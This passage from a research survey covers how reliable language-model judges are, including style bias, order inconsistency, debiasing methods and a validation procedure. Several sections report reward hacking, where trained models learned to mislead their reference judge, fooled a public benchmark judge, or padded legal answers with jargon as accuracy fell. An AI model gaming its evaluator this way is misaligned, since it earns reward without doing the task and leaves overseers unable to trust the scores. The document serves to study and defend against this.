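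The comparison still has flaws. The generative judge was trained with reinforcement learning after a short warm-up on written rationales, while the discriminative judge was trained with a loss on its scores. The generative judge's rate also includes three kinds of change that don't apply to a judge that scores one answer at a time, such as swapping the order of the answers. Leaving these out lowers untrained Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 26.9% to 24.6%, so these changes probably don't explain the generative judge's lead.

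Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the rationale itself helps. They replaced the warm-up on written rationales with a warm-up on verdicts alone, and kept the later training the same. The flip rate was 14.3% with verdicts alone, compared with 10.8% with rationales written by GPT-4o. With rationales from two other models it was 12.1% and 14.1%, so the benefit depends on which model writes them and may be negligible.

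None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of using a generative rather than a discriminative judge. Generative judges may resist style somewhat better after ordinary training, but training aimed at resisting style made a larger difference for both kinds.

### Changing the training pairs

If style predicts the label in the training data, an obvious remedy is to change the data until it doesn't. He and colleagues rewrote the worse answer in each pair so that it had one of the six habits, left the better answer alone, and trained the judge further on the new pairs. They did this with three discriminative judges and compared the results with further training on the same amount of ordinary data. These are the judges' accuracies on JudgeBiasBench:

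| Judge | Before | More ordinary data | Data aimed at style |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

The method improved the two weaker judges by several points more than ordinary data did, but added almost nothing for the judge that had already been trained on well-curated comparisons. Accuracy on JudgeBench, the harder test of reasoning and knowledge, changed by less than two points in every case.

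This remedy can also teach the judge to penalize length. In the five invented pairs above, the longer answer won three times. If we add one pair in which the worse answer is longer, the longer answer wins half the time, and rewarding length no longer lowers the loss. If we add five such pairs, the longer answer wins only three times in ten, and the loss is lowest when the judge takes 0.85 points off the longer answer.

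The judges that Zhou and colleagues trained may have learned to distrust an attractive style, because all the stylistic examples added to their training were wrong answers. After training, the discriminative judge built on Qwen2.5-7B was right about 80.5% of the restyled pairs but only 75.5% of the originals. The worse answer has the attractive style in most restyled pairs, so distrusting that style would help a judge on them. The selection by Gemini could also have made the restyled pairs easier. The judge's RM-Bench average rose slightly, from 69.8% to 71.3%, which is reassuring, but the published average doesn't separate Easy comparisons from Hard ones.

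Wang and colleagues changed how much each existing pair counts in training. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the judge's loss on each part of RM-Bench. They then used these estimates to calculate weights that should make the judge better on Hard comparisons and worse on Easy ones, and retrained it. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones, while the average barely changed.

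The fall on Easy comparisons is partly intended, because the judge had been getting some of them right thanks to its bias. But Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench's own categories, so gains on that benchmark are expected. On RewardBench 2, which they hadn't targeted, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. A version with separate targets for each subject raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

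### Correcting a trained judge

Other methods leave the training alone. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for each character:

corrected score = r − 0.001 × (number of characters)

An answer 500 characters longer than its rival then has to score more than 0.5 points higher to win. A more flexible method, locally weighted regression, estimates how scores usually vary with length and subtracts that variation.

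In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct for style inside the judge. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with a surface feature, such as length, bold type or exclamation marks. When the judge scores a new text, they hold each of these neurons at its median value, so that the feature can't affect the score through them. They do this to fewer than 2% of the judge's neurons, most of them in the early layers.

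The table shows what each method did to FsfairX on RM-Bench:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Holding neurons fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression reversed the judge's bias towards elaborate answers, leaving it with a bias towards plain ones about half as strong. It now did 20 points better when the better answer was the plainer one. Holding the neurons fixed had almost no effect on this judge. With a smaller judge, it raised accuracy on Hard comparisons from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered it slightly on Easy ones.

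Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off between Easy and Hard comparisons as an advantage of their method, but the effects were too small for much of a trade-off to appear. We should also expect some trade-off from a successful correction, because part of a biased judge's Easy score comes from the bias.

SteerRM, a related method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, has a larger effect. It finds features linked to style in a judge's internal activity and suppresses them. On another judge built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy by 10.3 points on Hard comparisons and lowered it by 5.5 points on Easy ones, and the average rose by 1.6 points.

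### Judges that check themselves

A generative judge can look for bias in its own verdict. Yin and colleagues tested this with three recent models and seven kinds of bias. In one condition the prompt warned the judge about the relevant bias before it decided. In the other, the judge reached a verdict, wrote an analysis of whether the bias had affected it, and then decided again. These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct verdicts:

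| Attractive feature | Opus 4.6, plain prompt | Opus 4.6, warned | Opus 4.6, reviewed | Gemma 4, plain prompt | Gemma 4, warned | Gemma 4, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

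Reviewing the verdict improved the result in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. In the exception, one model became slightly more sensitive to the order of the answers. Warnings had less consistent effects and slightly lowered all three models' accuracy on formatting.

A warning worked better than a review only for invented citations. Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of these pairs wrong. A warning corrected 62 of them, and a review corrected 28. In a typical failure, the model wrote in its review that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

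In the tests for citations, confidence and formatting, as in JudgeBiasBench, the wrong answer always has the attractive style, so a judge can do well by always rejecting that style. Yin and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the unaltered answers. Gemma's 51.0% on invented citations may partly reflect factual errors by the model, since the questions come from a dataset of common misconceptions.

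Still, strong judges seem able to correct some of their own bias by reviewing what they wrote, though this takes extra computation. A discriminative judge can't do this because it writes nothing to review.

### When style is evidence

A judge shouldn't ignore style altogether, because an argument is worse if readers can't work out what it claims. The Polish exam gives 10 of its 100 points for style and language, and the LMCA experts rate clarity separately and take it into account in the overall score. He et al. found that one judge also rewarded direct answers and explanations in ordered steps, which are often real improvements.

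In the study of research ideas, changing the style shifted ratings of clarity most, by 1.19 points on average. Part of that change is justified, since padding a text makes it less clear. But ratings of feasibility also changed, by 0.70 points, even though describing an experiment more enthusiastically doesn't make it easier to carry out.

Tone can be part of the content. Changing "it is possible that" to "it is definitively established that" changes the claim, and a good judge should mark down the second version if the evidence is weak. A real citation gives a reader some reason to believe a claim, but a judge that can't look up the source may not be able to tell a real citation from an invented one.

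Style can also be evidence of good reasoning, because people who reason carefully often write carefully. A judge that can't follow an argument may therefore do better than chance by looking at the prose. This works only while good prose is hard to produce without good reasoning. A language model can easily make any argument fluent, and it will learn to do so in training if fluency raises its score.

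## Tests a judge should pass beyond agreement with experts

A judge can agree well with experts on a test set and still fail in use, because the test set covers only some topics and authors, and researchers often run the judge with a single prompt. Rare mistakes also barely affect the result. If one kind of bad argument always fools the judge but makes up only 1% of the test set, it lowers accuracy by one point. But a model trained against that judge may learn to write that kind of argument almost every time.

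Many researchers skip even the basic step of checking a judge against people. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation, in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as a judge explicitly did this check.

### Swapping the order and looking for circles

If a judge prefers argument A to argument B, it should still do so when B is shown first. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. Researchers can check both without expert ratings.

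Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this for 13 models with a benchmark called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question, and the models judged every pair in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers were closer in quality. The hard version is more like best-of-N selection and training, where one model writes all the candidates. The table shows how often the two orders led to contradictory verdicts:

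| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (a sample of 50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures aren't quite comparable because different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

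When two verdicts on the same pair contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in at least 12.5% of its verdicts on the hard pairs, whatever the right answers are. Some of the contradictions may be random, since a model that samples its output can change its verdict even when the order of the texts stays the same. Repeating each comparison in the same order would show how often that happens.

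To test transitivity, Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change before they formed a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the average was 4.1. But each pair with contradictory verdicts requires at least one change, and those pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.1 (25% of 15). Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from the contradictory pairs, and circles such as A over B, B over C and C over A add little. (Some circles may go uncounted, because a contradictory pair can be settled either way.)

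A judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs. When a judge wrote its criteria once per question and used them for every pair, contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%. Training made five of the six judges tested more consistent, but made the sixth, a 3-billion-parameter model, less consistent.

A discriminative judge that scores each text separately passes both tests automatically, because the texts aren't presented in any order and numerical scores can't rank them in a circle. A judge that scored arguments by word count would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Among the 13 models, which all compared pairs, those that contradicted themselves more often also tended to make more errors on questions from RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.89. The tests are therefore good for rejecting unstable judges of pairs, but not for deciding whether a judge that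 compares texts is better than one that scores them separately.

A model that compares texts well does not necessarily score them well. When GPT-5 Chat scored texts separately, its scores matched its own comparisons on 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones. Tied scores may explain part of the gap, but testing a judge in the format it will use is safer.

### Changing the prompt, the scale and the reasoning effort

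Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on its setup. The judges read a very difficult exam question, the correct answer and a model's answer, then decided whether the model's answer was right. The researchers combined ten models with three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judges, and each assessed the same 600 answers.

Their average accuracy was 96.5%. All 60 agreed on 429 of the answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. Accuracy on the remaining 47 was only 64.4%. These ambiguous answers made up 8% of the test but accounted for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors.

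Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers labelled the answers. When at least 90% of the judges agreed, the majority verdict counted as correct, so no judge could be wrong about the 429 unanimous cases. The 96.5% may therefore be too high. But one would expect borderline cases to be less stable anyway. A slightly stricter judge will still accept an answer that is clearly right, but may reject one that is nearly right or oddly worded. The table shows how often verdicts changed when the researchers changed one part of the setup:

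| What changed | All 600 answers | 47 ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |

Lowering reasoning effort barely changed accuracy, from 96.5% to 96.4%. But the judges were given the correct answer, so this is weak evidence about how reasoning effort affects judging arguments without one.

Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a judge becomes stricter. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% with the shortest prompt to 96.0% with the most detailed one, but wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to 249 and wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226. The detailed prompt partly changed the task, because it instructed judges to reject an answer for one critical error even if the final answer looked plausible.

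The rating scale also mattered in another task, where judges rated how toxic sentences were. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with people's. On three of the scales, the judges' average ratings were off by 0.10 to 0.13 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, they were off by 0.31, mostly because the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did. A judge may read 0 as "neutral" and give it to a harmless sentence that should get −3. The ranking of the judges also changed with the prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 was the best of the ten models under four combinations but ninth under two others.

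Philosophical arguments have no correct answer to check against, so they probably resemble the 47 ambiguous cases more than the other 553. Anyone testing a judge of arguments should report the judge's results on disputed cases separately, and settle on the prompt and scale before comparing it with other judges.

### Moving to new topics and authors

A judge can learn patterns specific to one collection of texts and fail on another. For example, the judge that Gong and colleagues trained on management journals did much worse in other social sciences. Finding such failures is expensive if experts have to rate a large sample from every new field.

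*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by looking only at the cases where judges disagree most. The researchers had five models answer each of 1,000 prompts and ten discriminative judges score the answers. They then converted each judge's scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose judge A gives two answers 0.9 and 0.3, while judge B gives them 0.4 and 0.8. Judge A prefers the first answer by 0.6 and judge B prefers the second by 0.4, so the discrepancy is 1.0. For each of the 45 pairs of judges, the researchers kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancies and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer in each was better.

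The top judge agreed with Claude in 91.6% of its disputes and the bottom judge in 24.9%. The judges' ranking differed substantially from their ranking on RewardBench 2. The bottom judge, Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B, did markedly worse than expected from its benchmark result.

In a dispute, usually one judge is right and the other wrong, and the ten rates average about 50%. A judge that is right about nearly everything can still be wrong in most of its disputes with a slightly better judge, so a rate of 24.9% doesn't mean that the judge is worse than a coin flip on ordinary answers.

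Claude's verdicts are also a weak standard, since Claude may prefer the same style as some of the judges. A single extreme score can affect which cases the method picks, because the conversion uses each judge's highest and lowest scores. But the method would suit arguments well if experts gave the verdicts instead of Claude, because it can search thousands of unrated critiques for the few that would best show which of two judges to trust.

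The method finds disagreements, so it misses mistakes that all the judges share. A more direct test of transfer is to use topics and authors that are absent from the training data, so that recognising a familiar author can't help the judge.

### Accepting bad arguments and rejecting good ones

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges on stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. It covered 20 settings, with five combinations of writer and judge in each of four formats. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the writer's defence, both of these plus a critic's opening statement, or a full debate between writer and critic. In 14 of the 20 settings, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers.

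The six exceptions were the smallest judge in all four formats, and two strong judges when they saw only the answer. One of those strong judges, Claude Opus 4.5, shows how the format can change the type of error. These are its errors on puzzles that Opus 4.6 had answered, as a percentage of all its verdicts:

| What the judge saw | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 16.0% | 21.0% |
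| The answer and the writer's defence | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| The answer and both opening statements | 19.2% | 0.8% |

The writer's defence helped the judge recognise correct answers but also made wrong ones more convincing. Elasky and colleagues had a model review the judges' reasoning to find out why. On the puzzles, judges that accepted a wrong answer had usually adopted the writer's proposed rule without testing it properly. On the programming problems, the weaker judges mostly repeated the writer's claims as if they had checked them.

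The share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so it can understate how often the judge accepts wrong answers. In one of the programming tests, about 26% of the answers were wrong. After a full debate, the judge still accepted about a third of those, while it rejected only about 5% of the correct answers. Testers should report these two rates separately.

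Wrong acceptances are especially harmful when the judge's scores serve as rewards. If a judge accepts 85% of sound arguments but 95% of a certain kind of unsound one, training favours the unsound kind, even if the model rarely wrote it at the start. Wrong rejections are less harmful because the model still gets rewarded for other good answers, whereas a wrong answer that the judge reliably accepts lets the model earn reward without reasoning well. Elasky and colleagues say that wrong rejections only withhold reward from good answers, which slightly understates the harm. Methods such as GRPO make a rejected answer less probable, so a judge that always rejects unusual arguments would teach a model to avoid them.

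In best-of-N, rejecting one good candidate costs little if another good one remains. Accepting a bad candidate matters if it gets the highest score.

### Training a model against the judge

*Over-optimisation* happens when a model's score from the judge keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving or started getting worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this gap between score and quality grows predictably the more the model is optimised against the judge. To detect the gap, researchers need a second measure of quality that is not used in training.

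*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on rubric-based scores. On medical questions, the training score and a separate measure both rose at first, but the separate measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the separate measure fell 22 points from its peak.

A model's accuracy can start to fall almost immediately in training, even as its reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model in training for legal reasoning whose reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 new examples fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 examples, it got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and four right that it had got wrong.

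Training a model with a flawed judge doesn't always make the model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the outcome depends on whether the judge's errors favour behaviour that training can increase. For example, a judge that overrates legal jargon may do a lot of harm, because a model can easily learn to write more of it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds that the judge's accuracy among the best answers has the most influence on the result. A judge that can only separate terrible arguments from decent ones can score well on average on a test set, but it gives little useful guidance to a model that already argues decently.

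Two studies from 2026 compare discriminative and generative judges in training and reach opposite results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that served as the reference judge. The discriminative judges learned only from its scores. The generative judges also learned from its written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers used these judges to train three small models to answer general requests.

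All the models trained against discriminative judges over-optimised. Their training judges eventually gave most of them the highest possible score, while the reference judge's scores fell. A larger discriminative judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The reference judge's scores kept rising for models trained against generative judges. Test-set agreement would not have predicted this difference, since a discriminative judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference judge slightly better than a generative one with 4 billion (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 against 0.86).

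But the generative judges hadn't led to better answers. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one of the models and found that it had learned to mislead the reference judge instead of doing what users asked. The 8-billion-parameter model used the same approach to fool GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, and scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Writing a rationale wasn't enough to get even this result. The researchers also trained generative judges with reinforcement learning alone, without the reference judge's reasoning. One of these agreed with the reference judge as closely as the 4-billion-parameter judge had, but models trained against it over-optimised in the same way as models trained against discriminative judges.

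*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing. The reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on stories, gave its verdict without a rationale. Smaller judges learned to imitate its preferences, either by answering at once or by reasoning first. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on the test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered at once produced better writing models, according to the reference judge.

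Elo ratings score writers by their wins and losses. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the best writer trained by the judge that answered immediately reached 961. The writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. By then, an untrained reasoning judge had produced a writer rated 542. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better writers than the more accurate finished version did.

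In both studies the judges differed in training as well as form, so neither study isolates the effect of the rationale. Similarity to the reference judge could also explain the contradiction, because the judges that did best in each study were the ones most like it. The reference judge used by Liu, Yu and colleagues reasoned before scoring, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. The one used by Raychev and colleagues answered immediately, as did the judges that trained the best writers. A judge that misses the same faults as the reference judge will lead a model towards those faults, and the reference judge won't detect them. A small follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Neither study shows which kind of judge would produce writing that people think is better.

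### A validation procedure

It makes sense to start with the tests that take little effort, so that experts don't spend time on judges that would fail anyway. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, screened 37 models this way. They first dropped seven, mostly small models, because they often failed to give a verdict in a readable format. They then tested correctness, stability over repeated runs and the quality of the explanations.

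The order below extends this idea to judges of arguments. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but each step guards against a failure that the evidence shows can happen.

| Step | Test | Which judges need it | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the judge nearly always gives a readable verdict | Judges that write their verdict | All uses |
| 2 | Repeat the same judgement several times | Generative judges that sample their rationales | All uses |
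| 3 | Swap the order of the texts and look for circles | Judges that compare texts | All uses |
| 4 | Reword the prompt and change the rating scale | Judges that follow written instructions | All uses |
| 5 | Compare the scores with expert ratings and their ceiling | All | All uses |
| 6 | Rewrite the texts in other styles | All | All uses |
| 7 | Try new topics and authors | All | All uses |
| 8 | Measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately | All | Training, and any use with a pass mark |
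| 9 | Check the claims in the rationales | Generative judges | Training, and any use where people rely on the rationale |
| 10 | Have experts rate the answers that the judge picks from N candidates | All | Selecting and training |
| 11 | Run a short trial of the training | All | Training |

A discriminative judge with a scalar head can usually skip the first four steps, because it returns one number for one text and follows no instructions. A discriminative judge that answers "A" or "B" still needs the swap test, and one that reads its score from rating tokens still needs the prompt test.

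Steps 1 to 7 are enough to measure how well models argue if the judge doesn't favour any model being compared. A user who reports how many arguments pass a set mark also needs step 8.

If the judge will be used to select among candidates, the trial in step 10 should use at least as many candidates as the judge will face in practice. Its picks should be better than a random candidate and, where answers can be grouped, better than the majority answer.

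A judge used for training should go through every step that applies to it. During the trial run, experts should regularly rate a fresh sample of the model's answers without seeing the judge's scores. The sample should include many of the answers that the judge rates highest. If the judge's scores rise while the experts' ratings fall, the developers should stop and go back to an earlier version of the model. They can also retrain the judge on the new ratings, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that this brings smaller gains each time. A second automated judge can help choose which answers the experts read, but it can't replace the experts, because a model can learn to exploit flaws in both judges at once.
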